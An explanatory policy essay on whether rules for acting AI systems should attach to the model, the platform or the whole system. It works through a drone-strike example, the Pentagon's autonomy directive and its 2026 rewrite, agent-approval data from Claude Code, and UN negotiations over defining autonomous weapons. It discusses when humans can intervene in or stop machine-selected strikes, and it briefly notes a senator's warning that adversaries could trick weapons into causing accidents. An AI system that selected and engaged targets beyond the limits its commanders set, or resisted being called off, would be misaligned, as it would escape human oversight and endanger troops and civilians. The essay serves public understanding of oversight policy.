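# Should AI rules attach to the model, the platform or the whole system? Autonomous weapons and software agents

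## The parts of a system that acts, and three places to attach a rule

Autonomous weapons and software agents are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act as well as produce information. A weapon attacks a target, and an agent sends a payment or changes a file. Governments are writing rules for both, and a rule can apply to the model, the platform or the whole system. The model is the trained AI network, which only turns inputs into outputs until somebody connects it to other equipment. The platform is what a military fields or a company sells, such as a drone, a missile or a deployed software product. The whole system includes the platform, its models and other software, the communication links, the people who command and operate it, and the procedures they follow. Different people build, own and run these parts, so where a rule applies determines who has to comply. It also determines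 what an inspector examines, and two systems with the same model and platform can leave very different amounts of the work to people.

### One strike in three arrangements

Suppose a commander marks an area on a map and orders attacks on enemy armour inside it. At headquarters, software searches video and radar and flags one vehicle. A data link, the communication channel between headquarters and the weapon, passes the vehicle's location and description to a drone already in the air. A person at headquarters looks at the image and approves the strike. The drone flies to the location, finds the vehicle again with its own camera, and dives into it.

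The software at headquarters is targeting software, which combines sensor data, nominates targets or assigns weapons to them, usually away from the weapon itself. The person who approves is an operator, someone who uses or supervises the system while it is working. Above the operator is the command, which means the commander and the orders and routines the commander sets. The drone is the platform. It carries a small image-recognition model that only matches what the camera shows against the description from headquarters. The targeting software may well run a much larger model, so one strike can involve two models, one on the drone and one at headquarters.

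The same drone could operate under three arrangements at headquarters. In the first, an analyst watches the video unaided and picks the vehicle. In the second, the one just described, the software picks the vehicle and a person approves the choice. In the third, the software picks the vehicle and orders the strike, and nobody intervenes. The drone has the same airframe, warhead, camera and onboard model in all three, and it receives the same location, description and signal to go. An inspector who took it apart could not tell which arrangement it had served in, or even whether a person had seen the vehicle.

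Ukrainian forces already use many of these pieces. A defence source told Janes (2026), a defence-intelligence publisher, that the forces had sent more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area before it destroys itself against a target. The forces use AI guidance largely because of jamming. A pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, and says the crew could not have hit it without the extra guidance (Reuters, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). A Ukrainian ministry describes drones that switch from manual guidance to onboard control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026).

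Who chose the target is a separate matter. An earlier Janes report described Ukrainian drones that engage a target on their own, typically after an operator has selected it. The Hornet's catalogue entry lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but does not show how often a person had chosen the target before launch.

### Four meanings of "where the decision is made"

People who argue about whether a human or a machine made the decision in a strike like this may be talking about different things. They may mean who had the authority to order the strike, what picked this vehicle out from the others, when somebody could last have changed the outcome, or what physically released the force. The table gives the answers for the example, assuming that jamming cuts the data link once the drone has its orders.

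| | A person picks | Software picks, a person approves | Software picks, nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority | The commander | The commander | The commander |
| What picked the vehicle | The analyst | The targeting software | The targeting software |
| Last point at which someone could change the outcome | The analyst's choice | The operator's approval | The commander's order |
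| What released force | The drone | The drone | The drone |

An army can correctly say that a human commander decided on every one of these strikes, if "decided" means having authority over the strike. A critic who uses the word to mean selecting the target can also correctly say that a program decided in the version without intervention. More facts about the drone won't settle the disagreement, because the rows that differ describe what happened at headquarters.

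The last point at which someone can intervene changes most easily, because it depends on the link. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harop and the Harpy NG. In one mode, an operator supervises the weapon and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. In the other, which seems to be only for attacks on air-defence radars, the weapon searches and strikes without an operator. If the drone in the example worked like a supervised Harop, the link held and somebody was at the screen, the last chance to stop it would come a few seconds before impact under all three arrangements.

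Selection can also involve more than one part of the system, although the table gives it a single row. Headquarters chooses a vehicle, but the drone has to find it again and can get that wrong. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. The drone made this error regardless of who or what had picked the vehicle. Even the arrangement with the most human choice leaves part of the targeting to a machine, and that part is on the platform.

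### Why engineers attach autonomy to functions

For years the Pentagon funded studies that ranked unmanned vehicles by their "level of autonomy". The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised it to stop. The board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, objected that a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and that each can divide the work differently between person and computer. A drone may hold its course unaided while one person works the camera and another plans the next leg. Its functions are then at different levels of autonomy, so a single level cannot describe the whole vehicle.

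The division of work between people and software also changes over time and differs by rank. Software may handle take-off and landing and leave the middle of the flight to a pilot, or the reverse. The board distinguished the operator who controls a vehicle and its sensors, the section leader who plans and replans the mission, and the mission commander who assesses the wider situation. A computer, it noted, could take over or share the work of any of them. In 2012 most of the autonomy in use was at the operator's level, in flying and steering. The targeting software in the example works at a higher level, which is why changing its role does not change the drone. The board concluded that autonomy is a capability of people and machines working together, not "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation".

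The board was writing about design and purchasing, and it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. Its reassurance that humans supervise all such systems at some level is fairly weak, because the only supervision in the no-intervention arrangement is that a commander once marked a map. The argument about functions holds without this reassurance.

Boulanin and Verbruggen took the same approach, writing that treating autonomy as a general attribute of a system is imprecise, "if not meaningless". They wrote that a machine needs to sense, decide and act, whatever the task. A single machine may hold all the technology for this, or a network of machines may share it, which they called distributed autonomy. The example is distributed because headquarters and the drone both sense, headquarters makes most of the decisions, and the drone acts. They likewise counted everything needed to engage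 a target, including launch platforms, sensors, fire control and communication links, as one weapon system.

A single label for a whole machine can hide large differences in what its autonomy does. SIPRI used open sources to compile a dataset of 381 military systems as of April 2017. Some 277 could steer themselves at least partly, and 154 used autonomy for at least part of the targeting process. Of those 154, 50 used it only to aid a human who kept the decision to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without a human's direct involvement, and most of these were defences against incoming projectiles. For 31, the sources did not reveal which of these applied. The other 24, nearly all unarmed, found targets for somebody else to attack. A rule for "systems with autonomous targeting" would have treated a surveillance aircraft and a self-firing gun alike. The counts are now old. Machine learning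 in target recognition was still experimental when SIPRI compiled them, and the Hornet figures suggest how far that has changed.

Some functions raise more concern than others. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper that preceded the survey of the same title, distinguished "operational" functions such as navigation from "critical" ones. The most critical group is the use of force, which includes searching for, identifying, tracking, prioritising and attacking targets. In the example, these steps fall on both sides of the data link. The Pentagon also defines an autonomous weapon system by its functions, as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

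Carmakers have taken a similar approach, though they kept the levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels to whichever driving features are engaged at the time, so the same car can operate at different levels on different trips.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (2016), a book chapter, finds some definitions based on independence from outside direction, some on the capacity to learn, and others on how a system's internal states shape its behaviour. Learning and internal states are plausibly properties of a model, but independence is not, because even the most capable model has none if a person must approve everything it proposes. The three arrangements differ in how much independence they allow.

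### The same parts in civil software

A company's bookkeeper asks a model in a chat window which overdue invoices to pay. The model answers in text, and the bookkeeper decides whether to make the payments. The company then gives the same model a tool that sends payments and runs it in a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's instructions, memory, tools and stopping rules. The model is now an agent, and it may propose each payment and wait for approval or pay without asking. The neural network is the same in every case, so whether a mistake leads to a wrong transfer depends on the tools and scaffold around the network and on whether a person checks its output.

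Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much autonomy users give the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for approval of each action, but users can turn that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had therefore moved from approving actions beforehand to intervening during the work.

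Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that it depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. The company sells models, so a finding that spreads responsibility beyond the model is convenient for it. Still, others have reached much the same view. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the code around the model, without running the agent.

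### Three candidates for regulation

One argument for regulating the model is that a single trained network can go into thousands of products, along with any defect or dangerous skill it has. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms building target recognition as a standalone module, a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fits anything from a small piloted drone to a long-range one. A single rule on the module's software would cover all of these drones, while regulators who worked drone by drone would have to find the module in every airframe. The developer is also usually best placed to retrain the network, but often cannot know how it will be used, because a network that recognises trucks may serve a traffic survey or a strike. Partly for that reason, Boulanin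 and Verbruggen advised states, if they ever regulate research towards autonomous weapons, to concentrate on the late stage of development, when military and civilian products diverge. They thought controls on basic research would be hard to run and could threaten civilian innovation.

Platforms are easier to find. A drone has a maker, and customs officers can stop it at a border; a software product has a seller and default settings that a regulator can order the seller to change. In every version of the example, the platform also releases the force. Some weapons carry nearly the whole chain on board. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, whose crew can assign it an area and a type of target. The missile then searches the area, rejects whatever does not match, and attacks. A rule on this kind of platform would cover selection as well as release. Software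 upgrades make such a rule hard to keep current. The Defense Science Board urged the armed services to separate autonomy software from the vehicle so that they could upgrade the software without creating a new platform. A drone built this way may pass inspection and then behave differently after an upgrade.

A rule on the whole system is the only one of these that can tell the three arrangements apart. The version without intervention troubles people because nobody looked at the vehicle, which is a fact about how the parts connect. Similarly, the approval setting on the bookkeeper's agent matters more than anything inside the network. But a whole system has no obvious boundary. The Defense Science Board found that a single combat air patrol of drones could commonly have 170 people supporting it, even before targeting software and its suppliers were added. A legislator would have to say which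 of those people and companies belong to the system, and which of them is responsible for it. The arrangement can also change overnight, because a headquarters may only need to alter a setting to stop asking for approval, without changing the drones themselves.

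## How the Pentagon's directive classifies and reviews weapon systems

The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It is an internal order, not a statute, so it binds only the US armed forces and defence agencies, and the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it. A service that wants to develop or field a weapon classifies it under the directive, and the class determines whether senior officials have to approve it.

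### Sorting weapons by what the operator does

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. These weapons need not contain AI. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, is an autonomous weapon when its crew sets it to engage incoming missiles automatically. Even a highly capable AI model on a server is not an autonomous weapon.

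The Department of Defense counts weapon systems as autonomous if, after activation, they "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than how sophisticated the technology is.

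Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The class includes missiles that lock onto a target only after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on, so a missile's class can depend on how its crew aims it.

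An operator may also select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The 2023 version added a definition of such groups and ruled out general classes, such as all tanks of a given model.

In the drone strike described earlier, the weapon is semi-autonomous if an analyst picks the vehicle or approves one proposed by software, because an operator has selected the target. If headquarters software picks the vehicle and orders the strike with nobody intervening, no operator has selected the target. The drone and the software together then meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, provided the Pentagon counts them as one weapon system.

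The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* work alone, while the users of a semi-autonomous weapon *intend* it to attack only targets they have selected. A drone that could attack alone, but whose owners mean to approve every target, fits both definitions. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode of operation in which its users intend it to work autonomously.

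### Which weapons need senior approval

| Class | What the operator does | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an engagement that the weapon has started | Required, except for certain defensive uses and for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

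The defensive exemptions cover supervised weapons that fire at equipment, not people. One, which covers the Phalanx, is for protecting bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Another is for protecting drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. Non-lethal, non-kinetic force includes some kinds of electronic attack. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, but one that selects people as targets always needs senior approval.

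A weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts after research and prototyping, and the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must first agree to it. They examine the design and plans to check that the weapon will keep to a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, that the design limits the consequences of failure, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review of whether the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the group looks for evidence that the weapon, its crews and their procedures work as planned. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

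People who know the process describe it very differently. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls it "incredibly rigorous", while Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a simple checklist based on existing rules. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive and wants the services to stop treating it as an obstacle, so he has a reason to make the review sound light. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the Pentagon does not comment on the review of any particular weapon, as a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence-technology news site. Congress gets somewhat more information. Laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver.

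Classification gets less scrutiny than review. The services submit the weapons they believe need approval. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require them to record why a weapon is exempt, and a working group of officials will advise them if they ask. A service that wrongly classified a weapon as semi-autonomous would not necessarily have to defend the decision to the senior reviewers.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

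Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The research service adds that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

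The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Horowitz writes that the 2023 drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop", and gives examples of what they had in mind. When more missiles approach a ship than a sailor can track, the sailor switches the Phalanx to automatic. Horowitz counts both the commander's authorisation to defend the ship and the sailor's choice of when to switch as human judgment. He then imagines a future air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. After a pilot launches it, it searches with a camera and image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz sees little difference between this missile and today's radar-guided ones, except that its seeker is smarter.

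Horowitz's harder example is a future drone aircraft with orders to hunt enemy bombers in a war zone. It finds the bombers and fires at them itself, and the commander who authorised the mission exercises the human judgment. Horowitz accepts this if the software has passed the Pentagon's tests. He is more doubtful about an autonomous tank, because there are many more kinds of object on the ground that it could mistake for a target.

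These examples are consistent with the text, but they treat human judgment as the authority to order an attack. The commander has that authority even in the no-intervention arrangement, so the phrase alone would not rule that arrangement out. Elsewhere, the directive is more concrete and requires a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. The value of a commander's judgment then depends largely on how tight those limits are, and the directive does not require any particular tightness.

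Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the one on paper. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though American forces may well work that way. Horowitz complains that such statements make officers believe in a prohibition that does not exist. They could equally lead the public to think the directive requires a human operator in the loop.

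### How far the directive looks beyond the platform

Before development, the senior reviewers consider the weapon's design together with how the forces plan to use it, and check that the combination accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check training, tactics and doctrine, and check that the controls show a trained operator what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Somebody must monitor the fielded weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. If the algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer fits, the weapon must go through both rounds of approval again, in addition to any retesting.

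The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons that defended a staffed base, or the crewed vehicle or ship that carried them. The 2023 version added exemptions for networked defence, in which the weapon may stand somewhere other than the base it protects, and for defending uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz told reporters that the rewrite consisted of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", as Breaking Defense reported. That is fair for the definitions, but the exemptions became wider. The rewrite also dropped a rule about what certain weapons may do when they lose communications.

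Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the serious ethical, legal and security risks it sees in autonomous weapons.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, not to other autonomous systems. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, such as a program that breaks into enemy networks autonomously, and unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that decides by itself which vehicle to follow. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

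The exclusion of non-weapons matters most for targeting software. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. If officials decided that the software at headquarters was a separate planning tool, the software that chooses the vehicle in the no-intervention arrangement would be outside the directive. The drone would be inside it but hard to classify, since it neither chooses its target nor receives one from an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the chain of steps that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

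Software agents are also hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article prompted by the order to update the directive, discusses what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. The article finds it unclear where such agents would fall among the Pentagon's classes. An agent that only proposes plans has no weapon attached, so it probably fits none of the classes in the current text.

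### The Harpy, the Altius and a formation that scatters

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and dives into them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The directive supports that view if a crew launches the Harpy to search an area for a certain type of radar, because the crew has chosen only a general class of target, not a particular radar. Attacking enemy air defences is also not local defence, so a US service that wanted the Harpy for this purpose would need senior approval.

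The same Harpy could be classified differently depending on how its crew uses it. If the crew has already located one radar and times the launch so that no other is likely to be in range when the Harpy starts searching, the weapon resembles a missile that locks on after launch, which the directive classes as semi-autonomous. The comparison weakens the longer the Harpy loiters, because other radars may switch on.

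The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, raise the question of intent more directly. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets, coordinate with each other, and carry out a whole mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on every target. The article concludes that a weapon capable of autonomy is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one.

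Under the directive, the Altius would need senior approval only if its users intended to run it in an autonomous mode. Evidence of that intention would have to come from orders, training and the settings that crews use. In 2012 the Department of Defense anticipated that users' intentions might change, and barred combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US operations, from using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. The current version keeps this rule, so a commander who stops requiring approval of each target may need permission from Washington. Compliance depends on the commander, because the drone was already capable of operating autonomously.

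The last case starts with an uncontroversial choice of target. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, even if the drones stay inside the area the brigade assigned. In its view, such a search would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original choice. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

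If the operator selected individual tanks, they are still legitimate targets for a semi-autonomous weapon wherever they have gone. But the drones probably can't tell them apart from other tanks of the same model. In practice they would be looking for any such tank in the area, which is the kind of general target class the directive rules out. If the operator selected the formation itself, the target no longer exists. Either way, the requirement to break off or ask again when an attack can no longer go as intended suggests that the swarm should contact its operator. If it can't, it should stop. The directive does not spell this out for scattered groups, and the article recommends that the Pentagon do so.

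A swarm's class can also change during flight. The service decides months or years beforehand whether the swarm is semi-autonomous, based on its intended use. If the enemy then scatters, the same software can end up functioning as an autonomous weapon. Reviewers could require designers to prevent this, but a swarm that entered service as semi-autonomous never went through senior review.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

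On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews afterwards to keep up with AI's capabilities. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and for dependence on single suppliers, while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It calls for faster deployment, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, that definition would be hard to reconcile with a missile that nobody can call back, so the update could in principle be stricter on some weapons than the 2023 version.

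Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, expected the opposite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) objected that 90 days might not allow enough analysis of the risks, and that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also argued that one such accident could lead a host country to restrict US bases or overflights, which gives adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. His questions to Hegseth covered weapons and also software that recommends targets, which is outside the directive's present scope. He asked for answers by 26 June and had not had a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

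Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later, which is a reason to revise it often.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Weapons would have to allow humans to supervise them and to intervene in or end an attack, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The military would log failures and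 near misses in a central repository. Part of the language came from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as aiming to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

The draft still does not specify how much human judgment is required or, as NOTUS noted, what that judgment would look like. Its requirement that intervention be possible does not oblige anyone to look at a target before a strike. The draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work under realistic conditions, but according to the Arms Control Association, the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

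The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. A search in early December found no public text of an updated directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, so if there is one, its definitions are unknown. The defence committees in Congress may know more, since the law requires the Pentagon to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

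## How the UN expert group defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of parts

The Pentagon can set its own definition of an autonomous weapon, but international rules need one that rival armies will accept. Governments have looked for one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members are state delegations. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

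In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it between rounds of talks. A briefing from the chair's office, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2025), lists five parts of the draft: a working definition, international humanitarian law (which governs conduct in armed conflict), prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility.

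The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which delegates call a "characterization" because it sets the scope of the other paragraphs and creates no obligation of its own. The laws of war still apply to weapons that fall outside this definition, but the report's additional measures do not.

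### From an "integrated combination" to paragraph 25

Earlier in 2025 the draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Delegates had not settled whether such a system had to identify its targets as well as select and engage them. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a separate paper on these critical functions that the chair circulated in September.

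The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covered a weapon if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, or if its users meant only to damage equipment. At an online meeting in January, the chair explained that he had added "functionally", restored "identify" and replaced "user" with "operator", as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

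By June 2026, the words "functionally integrated" described only the components, and a new sentence excluded weapons whose targets people had chosen. Norway's delegate called the June version a marked step back, mainly because of that sentence. The group was still disputing both changes when it met for its last week.

### Whether headquarters software is part of the weapon

In the drone strike without intervention, the headquarters software and the drone count as an autonomous weapon only if the definition treats them as one combination.

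On 31 August, several delegations discussed weapons whose parts are in different places. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records Russia's delegate asking for a definition that covers both single devices and systems whose parts for selecting targets, or for command and control, are in separate units. Russia considered "functionally integrated" an elegant way to achieve this and wanted the words moved back in front of "combination". France's delegate read the definition as covering components that are not all in one place. The two countries agreed on this point even though France was open to negotiating a treaty and Russia was not.

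Israel objected that weapons often rely on a great deal of outside information, and that the word "functionally" could cover loosely connected elements. It proposed covering only a weapon's "integral" components. India worried that many of the components also have peaceful uses and that rules on them could hold back civilian research. The United States suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage a target. Its delegate wanted to make clear that the system as a whole performs these functions and that no single component has to.

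Israel's objection has some merit, because a drone may also depend on navigation satellites, and few people would call a satellite part of the drone. A test that counted only the components that identify, select or engage targets would exclude the satellite but include the headquarters software. The American wording is close to this test, although "enable" is broad enough to include the satellite.

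The chair then proposed describing the components as ones that "operate together". The United Nations transcript shows that by the next morning most speakers who addressed the phrase supported it, but for different reasons. South Africa thought it suited functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems. Israel, which wanted a narrower definition, said it addressed several of its concerns. The chair took the wording into informal talks that evening, and the public transcripts do not show which phrase the delegates chose.

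Either phrase would most naturally include a program that picks a target and sends it to a weapon over a data link, since the program and the weapon carry out one attack together. But governments that welcomed the same words for opposite reasons could apply them differently later. If a person at headquarters decides to strike the vehicle after seeing the software's suggestion, the strike falls outside paragraph 25, however much of the work the software did.

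### What "identify" adds

Since December 2025, the UN definition, unlike the Pentagon's, has required a weapon to identify targets as well as select and engage them. Norway told the group that identification had previously been an alternative to selection, and that accepting all three as requirements was a big concession. Italy wanted autonomy in all three functions. France said that a system with autonomy in only part of the targeting process would fall outside the definition.

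The added word could exclude some weapons from the definition. Suppose an analyst marks 20 enemy vehicles on a map, and a drone chooses which to hit. On a strict reading, the analyst has identified the targets and the drone only selects and engages them. The drone would then fall outside the definition, although the Pentagon might well count it as autonomous. But the drone still has to recognise each vehicle with its own camera, which is arguably a kind of identification. The June draft also kept a weapon within the definition when people had only determined "a set of potential targets", and 20 marked vehicles could be such a set.

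If software marks the vehicles, the effect of adding "identify" to the definition depends on what counts as part of the system. If the software and the drone count as one combination, that combination identifies, selects and engages the target, so the added word changes nothing. If a government treats the software as an outside source of information, the drone receives a target that has already been identified. The added word then puts the strike outside the definition, even though no person chose the vehicle.

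South Africa proposed that the definition also require a system to be able to "positively identify" its targets, which it hoped would help with accountability. Norway agreed that autonomous weapons should be able to do this, but pointed out that the definition would then exclude weapons that cannot, which are more worrying.

### Capability, design and lethal force

China wanted to limit the definition to systems designed to kill people. Israel and India also preferred the words "designed to", and Israel argued that a weapon's design best reflects its intended use. Norway replied that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes, and that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". Switzerland objected that the change would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

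The chair settled how to interpret the definition a few hours before the group adopted the report. He read several understandings into the formal record, which the United Nations transcribed. He stated that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition and that it does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to make it depend on these, but had not adopted them. He invited comments, and nobody disputed his account. His statement is not part of paragraph 25, but Ireland and Colombia later cited it as a basis for further work.

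Anduril's Altius drones would therefore meet the UN's capability test whatever their users intended, whereas under the Pentagon's directive the users' intention decides whether the drones need senior review. But paragraph 25 also excludes a system when people determine the specific target, which can change from one attack to the next. The same drone could fall outside the definition when its crew assigns it a particular vehicle and within it when the crew gives it only an area and a type of vehicle. Only the orders and records would show which applied in a given strike.

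Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". Russia wanted the definition to mention causing death to a person, and the United States proposed "with lethal force". Norway objected to Russia's wording because nobody could then classify a weapon until it had fired. Belgium feared that the American wording would leave out cyber and less-than-lethal weapons, and Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise. According to the chair's statement, the test for the manner of engagement is also what a system can do. A system that can use the kind of force described is therefore covered even when it only destroys an empty truck.

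### One convoy, or every tank in the area

The most detailed argument was about how much a person must decide before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. Under the June draft, a weapon fell outside the definition only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Designing or programming the system, or determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics, was not enough.

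The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, feared that "group of targets" could mean tanks in general, so a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank would escape the definition. Pakistan's delegate explained that this could easily happen because armed forces normally describe groups by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would cancel the sentence before it. A munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area would then be outside the rules, although weapons of that kind were the reason for the talks.

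As a remedy, the chair proposed writing "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Austria and others preferred "group of specific targets". Norway came to accept the chair's version and gave a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as an example of what it would exclude. In Norway's view, enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group of targets, even if an operator had picked out each of them.

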